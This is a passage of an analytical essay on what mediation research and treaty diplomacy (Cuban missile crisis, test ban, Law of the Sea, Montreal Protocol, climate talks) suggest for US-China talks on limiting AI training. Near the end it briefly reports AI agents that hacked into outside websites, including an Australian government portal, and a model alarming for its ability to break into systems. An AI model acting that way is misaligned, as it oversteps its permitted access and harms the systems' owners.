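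The kind of leverage a mediator has may also affect how long peace lasts. Lindsay Reid's 2017 study of civil war mediation between 1989 and 2006 distinguished "capability leverage", which comes from material power, from "credibility leverage", which comes from knowledge of the conflict and ties to the society. In Peace Science Digest's summary of the reasoning, a powerful mediator may coerce the disputants into an initial agreement without resolving the causes of the war, so that they return to fighting. Reid expected capability leverage to help with short-term success and credibility leverage to help with durable peace, and concluded that credibility leverage was the better foundation for lasting peace.

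Limits on AI training would face the first of these problems. If a mediator gave a country chips in return for accepting a limit, the country would keep the chips after the deliveries ended and could use them to exceed the limit. Rewards that depend on continued compliance, such as access to computing power that the supplier can switch off, would avoid this as long as the supplier was willing to enforce the agreement. The supplier would then be a guarantor, and the agreement would depend on its politics as well as those of the parties.

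### Teams with ties to both sides

Almost half of the civil war mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator. Menninga studied whether these mediators' biases could offset each other. For every effort in that period, she combined the mediators' ties into a single measure of balance. She expected teams that included a friend of each side to do better, because they can inform and reassure both.

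Menninga found that balanced teams were more likely to obtain a signed agreement, but only when the team was small. In large teams, disputants can shop around for the mediator that asks least of them, mediators can send conflicting messages, and each can leave the difficult work to another. In Burundi, for example, mediators who failed to coordinate undermined the peace process by giving the parties different signals. Balance also affected whether the agreement stopped the violence in the short term, but not in the way she had expected, so there is better evidence that balanced teams help produce agreements than that they help bring peace.

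*Leanings and Dealings* reached a similar conclusion from different data. It covers all civil war mediation by international organisations from 1975 to 2004 and measures an organisation's bias by what its member states did in the conflict. Organisations whose members supported both sides were more successful than those whose members stayed out. Organisations with significant trade leverage also did better. Very few organisations were neutral towards the combatants.

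The two studies suggest that having ties to both sides is better than having ties to neither. Another possible reason for this has little to do with trust or information. An organisation whose members arm both sides includes the governments that keep the war going. When those governments want peace, they can cut off supplies, and the organisation gets credit for a settlement that their change of policy made possible. They might have achieved as much by meeting outside any organisation.

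A neutral mediator can sometimes help by first engaging the parties' patrons. Svensson cites Sweden, which mediated between the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization in the late 1980s and so helped turn Israel's main supporter into a mediator. In a dispute between the United States and China, neither party has a patron of comparable power. An American ally and a government close to Beijing could form a balanced team, but neither could cut off its friend's money or computing power as a patron of rebels can cut off their weapons. Such a team could offer information and reassurance, which is why Menninga expects balance to work, but it could not apply the pressure that may explain the results in *Leanings and Dealings*.

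### Legitimacy without resources

Duursma (2020), in *African Mediators Outperform Their Non-African Counterparts*, reports that in armed conflicts in Africa between 1960 and 2017, mediation by African third parties was more likely than outside mediation to produce a peace agreement, and the agreements were more likely to last. Most writers on African conflicts had previously assumed that African mediators were too poor to succeed. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that mediators succeed mainly through money and military power.

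Duursma attributes the difference to legitimacy. African governments share a commitment to sovereignty and African unity, and a hostility to foreign domination. A leader who dismisses a European mediator as a colonial meddler cannot easily say the same of the African Union. Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, accepted mediation by a regional African body in 1994 even though he had vowed to destroy the southern rebels, and both sides kept attending its sessions under pressure from their peers. The companion article, *African Solutions to African Challenges* (2020), argues that a legitimate mediator can keep looking for acceptable terms after one without legitimacy would have had to stop.

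In Duursma's account, legitimate mediators succeed through patience as well as persuasion. The Sudanese talks took until 2005 to produce a settlement, and Duursma acknowledges that American pressure helped move the parties towards compromise. Patience also helped the Vatican mediate the Beagle Channel dispute.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of legitimacy from the effects of other things African mediators have in common, because its variable records only whether a mediator is African. These mediators often live near the conflict, know the leaders personally and will have to deal with the consequences if talks fail. Any of these could improve their results, although Duursma does not regard proximity and local knowledge as the main explanation. African mediators may also enter different disputes, or enter them at a different stage.

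*Partnering to make peace* (Duursma 2017) also makes the case against resources less clear. It covered all mediation efforts in African civil wars between 1960 and 2012 and likewise found African mediators far more effective than outsiders. But according to the World Peace Foundation's account of the research, African and non-African mediators working together did better than either alone, especially when they coordinated and the Africans led. If so, outside money and power were useful when a mediator that the parties considered legitimate directed their use.

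It is unclear who would have comparable standing in AI disputes. The African Union can appeal to a shared history and to norms that its members have endorsed for decades. Governments and AI developers have no such common identity, although scientists from rival countries might come closer to one than their governments do. The finding supports choosing a mediator whom the parties would be embarrassed to reject, but that may be a different mediator for each party.

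### Who gets the hard cases

All these comparisons are vulnerable to the selection effect. Imagine 100 disputes mediated by strong mediators and 100 by impartial ones, with these results:

| | Hard disputes settled | Easy disputes settled | All disputes settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong mediators** | 24 of 80 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |
| **Impartial mediators** | 4 of 20 (20%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

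The strong mediators settled a larger share of both hard and easy disputes, by ten percentage points in each case. Their overall settlement rate was 14 points lower than the impartial mediators' because they took four times as many of the hard disputes. If each group had mediated 50 hard disputes and 50 easy ones, the strong mediators would have settled 50 per cent and the impartial ones 40 per cent.

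The distortion can also exaggerate the strong mediators' advantage. If the success rates stay the same but the strong mediators take 20 hard disputes and 80 easy ones, while the impartial mediators take 80 hard and 20 easy, the strong settle 62 per cent and the impartial 28 per cent. The same ten-point advantage can therefore appear as a 14-point disadvantage or a 34-point lead, depending on which mediators take the hard disputes.

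Both patterns are plausible. Menninga, citing work by Scott Gartner and Jacob Bercovitch, notes that mediation as a whole tends to occur in the most difficult disputes, which the parties could not settle by themselves. That would make mediators look less useful than they are. In a research project on where mediators go, Svensson considered whether governments pick the easy conflicts and leave the hardest to the United Nations. If they do, raw success rates make governments, many of which are powerful and biased, look too effective compared with the United Nations, which tries to be impartial.

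*Intervention without leverage* (Beardsley 2009) found that weak mediators are less common where there is substantial foreign investment and where neighbouring states are strong. The likely reason is that powerful governments handle the disputes that affect their own interests. The paper also considers whether some disputants accept mediation insincerely, using Norway's work in Sri Lanka as an example. A party that only wants to gain time has reason to prefer a mediator that cannot punish it, and the mediator's record will then suffer for a failure it could not have prevented.

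*International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (Beber 2012) argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to volunteer. A government usually offers to mediate because it has a stake in the dispute, and a government with a stake is often biased. Beber claims that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. If he is right, someone who studied only actual mediations would seldom see the best candidates.

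The argument depends on the claim that bias reduces effectiveness, for which Beber offers qualitative evidence. Svensson's statistics suggest the opposite, and Svensson, who cites Beber, still held in 2013 that biased mediators are more effective overall. But Svensson's figures come from mediators who volunteered, so they cannot show what the reluctant ones would have achieved. Beber's cases, in turn, do not show that selection explains Svensson's pattern. Deciding between them would require a study of mediators who entered disputes for reasons unrelated to their chances of success.

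One of the two main ways researchers correct for selection is to compare similar disputes, as the table does by separating hard ones from easy ones. This works only if they have recorded what made a dispute hard. They have records of casualties and duration, but not of a leader's private determination to win, which the mediators who stayed away may have known about.

The other way is to model selection itself. Lee uses a Heckman selection model, which links an equation for how likely mediation is in each dispute to one for how well it goes where it happens, and allows unrecorded factors to affect both. To do this reliably, researchers need a variable that affects whether a mediator gets involved but not whether the mediator succeeds, such as whether a foreign minister is busy with an election at home. Such variables are hard to find in a dataset, and without one the correction depends heavily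 on mathematical assumptions about the unrecorded factors.

The same difficulty applies to durability. If forceful mediators take on disputes between the bitterest enemies, their agreements would break down more often even if pressure did no harm. Beardsley's explanation is still plausible, because it gives a reason for agreements to fail when the mediator's influence declines, and bitter enmity alone would not explain that timing.

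### Results by measure of success

The table groups the statistical findings by the result each study measured. The findings from Lee and *Leanings and Dealings* are grouped with those on signed agreements, though both concern mediation success more generally.

| Measure of success | What helped | Agreement and conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **A signed agreement or other immediate success** | Manipulation (Beardsley and colleagues); bias towards the government (Svensson); small balanced teams (Menninga); ties to both sides and trade leverage (*Leanings and Dealings*); impartiality and interest combined (Lee); African mediators with few resources (Duursma) | Two studies favour ties to both sides. Two find that power helps, but the African mediators did better than richer outsiders. Beber doubts that bias helps at all. |
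| **Strong terms** | Bias towards either side (Svensson) | No other study here measured this. Che, in E-International Relations, disputes its value if the parties do not carry out the terms. |
| **An end to the crisis or the violence** | Manipulation, in crises between states (Beardsley and colleagues) | Balanced teams affected violence in civil wars, but in unexpected ways (Menninga). |
| **Lasting peace or lower tension** | Facilitation (Beardsley and colleagues); knowledge and ties to the society (Reid, as reported in Peace Science Digest); African mediators (Duursma) | All three favour something other than material power. Beardsley finds that mediated agreements can weaken as the mediator's influence declines. |

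## Third parties in great-power talks and treaty conferences

Most of these statistics come from conflicts in which some outside power could arm, fund or threaten at least one side. No outsider has that kind of leverage over the United States or China, and a treaty on AI would probably have many more parties than a civil war. Cold War diplomacy and large treaty conferences are closer comparisons. During the Cold War, third parties tried to help the superpowers settle disputes without being able to coerce either. In large treaty conferences, the chair often does much of a mediator's work.

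### U Thant and the Cuban missile crisis, 1962

On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop ships carrying weapons there. U Thant, a Burmese diplomat, was then only the acting secretary-general of the UN, with no forces to send and nothing to offer either government. According to *Unsung Mediator*, smaller and neutral UN members urged him to step in. On 24 October he proposed to both Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, that the Soviet Union stop shipping arms to Cuba and the United States suspend its blockade for two or three weeks so that the two governments could talk.

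Khrushchev accepted the next day. *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009) describes how many of Kennedy's advisers derided the idea, but Kennedy saw a use for Thant and asked him to send a second message. This one asked more narrowly that Soviet ships stay away from the blockade line for a short time and that the Americans avoid a confrontation, and both leaders agreed. Kennedy could hardly have proposed this himself without seeming to doubt his own blockade, and Khrushchev could hold ships back more easily at the request of the UN than at the request of the US Navy.

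Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, later told the Senate that Thant's intervention had diverted the Soviet ships and was the "indispensable first step" towards a settlement. *Gambling with armageddon*, by the historian Sherwin (2020), also gives Thant a critical role. But Stevenson was at least partly wrong about the ships. The journalist Michael Dobbs, who reconstructed their positions, found that the ships carrying missiles had turned back on 23 October, the day before Thant wrote. Thant's appeals can only have affected the ships that kept going, though a clash over one of those could still have started a war.

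Thant also pressed for the bargain that ended the crisis, under which Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba and Kennedy promised not to invade. Kennedy's brother Robert separately assured the Soviet ambassador, without using a third party, that American missiles would leave Turkey. That assurance may have mattered as much as the public promise. Thant therefore seems to have given the two governments time and a way to save face, while they worked out most of the terms themselves.

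He had less success with verification. At the end of October he flew to Havana to arrange for UN inspectors to watch the Soviets dismantle the missiles, but Fidel Castro, whom the superpowers had not consulted, refused. The Soviets instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that the Americans could photograph them. A limit on AI training could meet the same refusal if two governments agreed to inspections in a third country that had not been part of the talks.

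### The eight non-aligned states and the test ban

Earlier in 1962, the eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva had tried to solve a verification problem for the superpowers. The eight were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The nuclear powers wanted to ban nuclear tests but disagreed about how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States and Britain insisted on international inspection of unexplained tremors inside the Soviet Union. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* reproduces a joint statement in which they repeated this demand. The Soviet Union saw such inspection as a cover for spying.

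On 16 April the eight submitted a joint memorandum. It proposed that each country watch for tests from its own observation posts and that an international commission of scientists study the data. After a suspicious event, the country concerned would give the commission the facts and could invite it to visit. According to United Nations records, the eight told the committee that they were offering new ideas and had not drafted a complete treaty.

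The memorandum did not make clear whether a country had to invite the scientists if they asked to come, and each side read it in its own favour. According to the United Nations record of the session, the Soviet delegate took it to mean that national posts would replace international ones, and accepted that principle as a basis for agreement. The American delegation was warier. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, its cable home, reports that it had spent four weeks addressing its statements mainly to the memorandum while taking care not to give up any part of the American position.

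The eight had given the superpowers something to discuss and had made it awkward for either to walk out, but they had not changed what either would accept. The Western powers did later agree to nationally run posts, though advances in seismology gave them a reason to do so anyway. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering two or three. In July the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow without the eight and quickly agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground. Tests in the air, in space or under water could be detected from outside, so the treaty needed no inspectors and left the dispute over inspections unsettled.

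The neutral states' technical work was more useful later. In 1976 Sweden persuaded the Geneva conference to set up a group of scientific experts, who spent years designing and testing a worldwide exchange of seismic data. The monitoring system for the ban on all nuclear tests, negotiated in the 1990s, drew on that work. Neutral countries might similarly develop ways to check what runs on AI chips before the leading states are ready to accept such checks.

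### The powers of a conference chair

A conference of 150 states usually has a chair rather than an outside mediator. The chair's formal powers are to open and close sessions, call on speakers, rule on procedure and announce decisions. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, the political scientist Tallberg (2006) explains how chairs still shape treaties. His theory combines ideas about bargaining with ideas first developed to study American politics. He intends it for multilateral talks in general but tested it mainly on the European Union, in a separate book.

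A chair who controls the agenda can decide which issues come first, how often delegates meet, and whether they meet together or in small groups. In private meetings, delegations tell the chair what they could accept, which they conceal from one another. The chair can use this information to write a single negotiating text, a draft that replaces the competing proposals, as Carter's staff did at Camp David.

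Suppose one bloc of states would accept any ceiling on training runs up to 60 units but publicly demands 40. A second bloc would accept any ceiling of 45 or more but publicly demands 70. Their public demands are 30 units apart, but a chair who knows both limits can see that any ceiling from 45 to 60 would work. If the chair's own country wants strict limits, the chair can propose 46, and both blocs will accept if they think the alternative is no treaty. Tallberg expects chairs to use their position both to help the parties agree and to steer the agreement towards their own preference.

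The voting rule affects how much a chair can influence the outcome. If a third bloc needs a ceiling of at least 55, a chair who must get everyone's consent can only choose between 55 and 60. Under majority voting, the chair can still propose 46 without the third bloc's support.

The theory depends on states telling the chair roughly the truth. Fey and Ramsay's objection applies here too, because a bloc has as much reason to bluff to an influential chair as to its opponents. The chair is therefore likely to have a better picture of the parties' limits than they have of each other's, but still a distorted one.

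The chair also needs states' permission to hold closed meetings or impose a compromise text. Rules of procedure do not entitle it to do either, and where decisions need consensus, one determined objector can prevent both. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, argue that states allow both when they think the chair competent, fair and well disposed towards them. Tallberg sketches a rival to his own theory, in which a chair's influence comes from legitimacy and disappears if the chair seems partial. The two accounts are compatible, since information and drafting give a chair the means to influence a treaty, and states entrust both to a chair with a reputation for fairness.

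A chair with enough power outside the room may not need that reputation. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the disarmament committee in which the eight sat. Blavoukos and Bourantonis (2015), in *Issue Salience and Controversy*, show that the two powers used this position to move the agenda from disarmament, which the UN General Assembly wanted, to arms control, which suited them. In the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they sponsored a resolution that set a deadline of March 1968, before the states without nuclear weapons could meet and agree on a common position. They then presented take-it-or-leave-it drafts, with a few concessions near the end. The committee worked by unanimity, so any member could have objected, but none wanted the blame for failure.

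The non-aligned states came to resent the joint chairmanship and demanded an end to it during the 1970s, and in 1978 a rotating chair replaced it. The United States and China could probably dominate an AI conference in the same way for some years, particularly if other governments thought a treaty written by the two was better than none.

### Tommy Koh and the Law of the Sea

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea lasted from 1973 to 1982 and covered subjects from fishing to passage through straits. Its hardest subject was deep-seabed mining. Industrial countries had the technology and wanted easy access for their companies. Developing countries wanted an international authority to control mining and share the proceeds. A lecture outline by Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who became the conference's last president, lists at least thirteen interest groups, including landlocked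 states, archipelagos and countries that mined the same metals on land.

In 1975, after six weeks of deadlock, delegates asked the chairs of the three main committees to write a single text (Lake, *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*). Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed mining, belonged to the developing countries' bloc. In 1977 an informal group led by the Norwegian minister Jens Evensen produced a text that both sides accepted as a basis for negotiation. After the session ended, Engo circulated his own draft, which changed that text to favour the bloc's most uncompromising members. The United States considered leaving the conference, and delegates changed the rules so that no chair could revise a text alone. As Tallberg would predict, Engo used his position as chair to help his own side, and the need for consensus stopped him.

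Koh handled part of the same dispute differently. From 1978 he led the group negotiating what mining companies would pay. Few delegations could judge whether a proposed fee would ruin a mine or barely affect it, and each distrusted the others' figures. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a computer model of a mining project, and Koh encouraged delegates to question its makers and test proposals on it. The model was American, but it showed that some claims on both sides were exaggerated, and delegates came to rely on it. Koh could then suggest terms that delegates could check against the model instead of taking his word for them.

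Koh became president in 1981, just as the new Reagan administration replaced most of the American negotiators and began a year-long review. According to *Why Did the United States Reject the Convention?*, the Americans refused to discuss substance that year and returned in 1982 with demands for specific changes. The conference offered guaranteed mining rights to companies that had already invested in exploration, but this did not win American support. On 30 April 1982 delegates adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982) reports that the American vote against it disturbed even some mining companies, and that Koh was "both surprised and disappointed".

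Koh's fairness helped 130 states agree on a very complicated treaty, but it could not win over the United States, which led in the technology under dispute and had changed its mind about what it wanted. Even after a further agreement in 1994 rewrote the mining rules largely to meet American objections, the United States had still not joined the convention when Koh (2022) marked its fortieth anniversary in *The United States and the UN Convention*. An AI treaty adopted over the objection of the United States or China would be in a worse position, because a limit on training runs would achieve little if either country stayed out, while most of the law of the sea works without American membership.

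### Mostafa Tolba and the Montreal Protocol

Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist, headed the UN Environment Programme when governments negotiated limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat, formally chaired the talks, but Tolba ran the small private meetings on the size of the cuts. Tolba had no national stake in the result and was unbiased between the main producers, but he was not neutral about the outcome, since he openly wanted deep cuts.

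The United States wanted to phase out nearly all CFCs, while the European Community preferred to cap production at roughly its existing level. In April 1987 Tolba took about ten heads of delegation aside and worked with them on a text of his own. The same month, scientists his agency had convened compared their models of the ozone layer and found that they largely agreed, which made the forecasts harder for governments to dispute. In September, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which in its original form would halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

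Tolba pressed the parties hard in private and in public, but he had few rewards or penalties to offer. The economic pressure came from members of the US Congress, who threatened to restrict imports from countries that did not act, and from the protocol itself, which barred trade in CFCs with states that stayed out. American producers led by DuPont had come to support international limits in 1986, partly because they feared that the United States would otherwise regulate them on its own. Tolba probably got a stronger agreement out of governments that were already under pressure to reach one. It is hard to say how much stronger, because the two sides might have settled on a cut of about half without him.

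Developing countries tolerated Tolba's closed meetings, although few of these countries attended. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten more years to comply, and most used few CFCs at the time. Tolba also came from a developing country and led an agency based in Nairobi. The hosts of the Copenhagen climate conference had none of these advantages when they held similar meetings.

### Copenhagen, Cancún and Paris

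Denmark won the presidency of the 2009 climate conference partly by promising Brazil and other developing countries an unbiased process and a legally binding treaty. By October the formal talks were stuck on a 200-page text with about 2,000 disputed passages. The Danish prime minister's office, which thought the UN process was hopeless, began privately testing a shorter text with the United States, its allies and a few others. It also dropped the promise of a binding treaty. The Danish negotiator whom developing countries knew best left the team, according to Walker and Biedenkopf.

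On the second day of the conference, a version of the Danish text leaked to *The Guardian*. Most delegations had not known it existed, and it leaned towards the American position. When the Danes announced in the second week that they would present a compromise, delegations refused to let them, even though they had not seen it. One experienced negotiator told Walker and Biedenkopf that the text was balanced and realistic, but that by then nobody trusted the Danes. Developing countries also blocked closed meetings, and the conference lost a day to arguments about procedure. President Obama and the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, India and China finally agreed on a short accord among themselves. By the time the accord reached the last session, most heads of government had flown home, and five countries prevented its adoption.

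Six years later in Paris, the French presidency also held closed meetings and wrote its own text, and delegations accepted this. French ministers and diplomats had spent a year visiting other governments, and during the conference they would meet privately with any delegation at any hour. They put Claudia Salerno, the Venezuelan who had bloodied her hand banging for attention in Copenhagen, in charge of the talks on the treaty's preamble. They moved all business behind closed doors only in the final days. They also used their control of the text to favour more ambitious wording, much as Tallberg's self-interested chair would. Few delegates objected, and those whom Walker and Biedenkopf interviewed still described the process as open.

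The interviewees knew how each conference had ended, and people pleased with a treaty tend to think well of whoever ran the talks. Much else had also changed by 2015, as Walker and Biedenkopf acknowledge. The United States and China had issued a joint declaration on climate the year before, renewable energy had become much cheaper, and countries could now set their own targets. The Danes had been less competent, a different fault from partiality. Their prime minister at one point called for a vote in a body that decides by consensus.

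A better comparison may be the conference in Cancún in December 2010, before most of these changes. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, consulted widely and got delegates to adopt much of what Copenhagen had rejected. Bolivia objected, but she declared consensus anyway, to applause. Her conduct was not the only difference, since governments had had a year to get used to the terms. But the outcome suggests that delegates in Copenhagen objected to the process at least as much as to the terms.

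The Danes had to find out early what the largest emitters would accept, because a treaty without those countries would have been pointless. The host of an AI conference would likewise have to consult Washington and Beijing first. It would probably do better to announce these consultations, report on them to the other delegations and let the two governments present any resulting text under their own names.

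### How closely these talks resemble AI

| Talks | Main parties | Private firms | Checking compliance | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test ban, 1962–63** | Three nuclear powers, with other states advising | Marginal | Easy from a distance, except for underground tests | Moderate |
| **Law of the Sea, 1973–82** | About 150 states | A few mining groups, not yet in business | Fairly easy: mining ships are visible | Slow |
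| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | About 25 at first | A few large chemical companies | Fairly easy: few factories made CFCs | Moderate |
| **Climate talks, 2009–15** | About 195 | Firms in every industry | Mostly national reports | Slow |
| **Limits on AI training** | Two leading states and a few others, perhaps many more later | A few frontier developers, chip makers and cloud companies | Large data centres are visible, but what runs in them is not | Very fast |

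The Montreal Protocol is the closest match to AI in the role of private firms, because a few companies in a few countries made most CFCs. But DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a frontier developer that gave up its largest training runs would have nothing comparable to sell instead. No army depended on CFCs for an advantage over its rivals, either. Tolba's success is therefore a better guide to dealing with companies that could profit from a limit than with those that would lose from one.

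AI is closer to the test ban in its military stakes and the difficulty of verification. The negotiators of 1963 could ban the tests they could detect and leave out the rest. The AI equivalent would be to limit the number of chips in a data centre but not how they are used, and developers could then keep improving their models within the limit. Inspecting how the chips are used could expose trade secrets. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that the United States rejected a verification scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' proprietary information. The convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons programme that defectors eventually exposed.

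Rivals may also prefer to check compliance themselves. Under the START treaties on nuclear arms, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and a commission of the two governments handled complaints, with no third party involved. The arrangement worked for years. Wasil and colleagues describe how it broke down after Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Neutral inspectors might have lasted a little longer, but Russia could have expelled them too.

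The biggest mismatch between all these precedents and AI is speed. The Law of the Sea conference took nine years, and the Vatican needed almost six to settle the Beagle Channel dispute. A ceiling on training runs could be out of date within months if developers found ways to get the same results with less computing. The Montreal Protocol has the most useful answer. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty, by a qualified majority if they cannot reach consensus, and they have done so repeatedly on the advice of standing expert panels. An AI agreement with a similar clause would need a trusted chair and trusted experts long after it was signed. The United States and China would also have to accept that others might outvote them, which neither has an obvious reason to do.

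## Who has brokered talks on advanced AI so far

Switzerland, Britain, Singapore, the United Nations and several private groups have brought people together to talk about advanced AI. Most only convened the talks, though some also supplied a draft. When the United States and China have agreed with each other on AI, they appear to have written the proposals and settled the terms without help.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

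Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. White House and State Department officials met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Nothing in the participants' accounts suggests that Switzerland did more than provide the location.

The meeting went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese dismissed their worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The account relies heavily on former American officials, so Chinese participants might describe the meeting differently. The two governments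 published separate summaries and held no second round while Biden was in office.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. The commitment is narrow, since AI could still help to detect an attack or plan a response as long as a person decides whether to launch. It was also a small concession, because the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment, and in May an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. The idea therefore came from one of the parties, and Peru only hosted the summit.

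### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it did not seem particularly interested. According to the Los Angeles Times, the administration changed its mind in spring 2026 because of Mythos, a model whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both capitals. Its American developer, Anthropic, had kept it from general release. Zartman and Touval held that a mediator cannot create the parties' need for a settlement, and in this case the need arose without a mediator.

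Donald Trump's trip to Beijing in mid-May was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). During the summit his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the "two AI superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* took this as grounds for cautious optimism. The Wire China reported that the two sides agreed to hold further government talks on AI. American media had named three topics for the summit (unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups), but neither government had officially confirmed the list.

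Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held talks in Geneva. On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

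At the summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet again by November. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry and the White House described these outcomes similarly, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" instead of "AI" and claimed that both leaders had agreed to the phrase.

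Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether it would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would sit at each end. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a harder problem, which is how a government could show that it had not ordered an attack if AI agents from its country got into the other country's infrastructure. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its agents hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. A government could use a direct line to deny involvement quickly, but a guilty government would issue the same denial, so the denial would be what Kydd calls cheap talk.

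### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, had recommended much the same two and a half years earlier, arguing that testing standards are politically achievable because they mostly concern civilian products.

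Trump and Xi met for about an hour at the APEC summit in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected.

The two sides have given different accounts of what the leaders agreed on. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to communicate more about AI's safety risks and to keep the technology under human control. This reads more like an appeal by Xi than a record of a deal.

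Bessent claimed more in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target on a routine patrol would violate the first rule, but perhaps not the second. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there is no text to show which rule the leaders meant.

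On the day of the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the promise on military AI would work.

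The Shenzhen promise covers far more than the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, but it is much less firmly established. Mediators commonly get both parties to approve the same words before they leave, as Carter's staff did at Camp David. The host in Shenzhen was one of the parties, as in Beijing and Washington. Of these meetings since Woodside, only Geneva and Lima took place in a third country.

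Trump and Xi had another chance to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said Washington saw the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. The meeting was still to come on 4 December, according to *G20*, a Greek news report from Enikos. AsiaOne expected it to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce, and did not mention AI as a topic.

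### Unofficial channels

Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts or former officials from rival states, began before the government talks. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019. Its early leaders were John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Participants have discussed military uses of AI and compiled a joint glossary of terms.

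Neither institution can reward or punish a government, but both have access to officials because each is well connected in its own capital. Their members resemble Kriesberg's quasi-mediators. Such people can test an idea that an official would not want to propose, though they may be reluctant to say anything their own government would dislike.

In July and October 2023 the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation known for its work on conflicts in the Middle East, brought people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere to Geneva to meet Chinese experts. The Financial Times disclosed the meetings in January 2024 and reported that American, British and Chinese officials had known about them. The Shaikh Group had no leverage over anyone present, and the participants announced no agreement. Keeping the meetings private may have been useful, since a company that talks to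 Chinese institutions about its most advanced technology can expect hostile questions in Washington.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. The conveners include Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The group first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, it proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. In Venice that September, it called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies and for ways to verify developers' safety claims.

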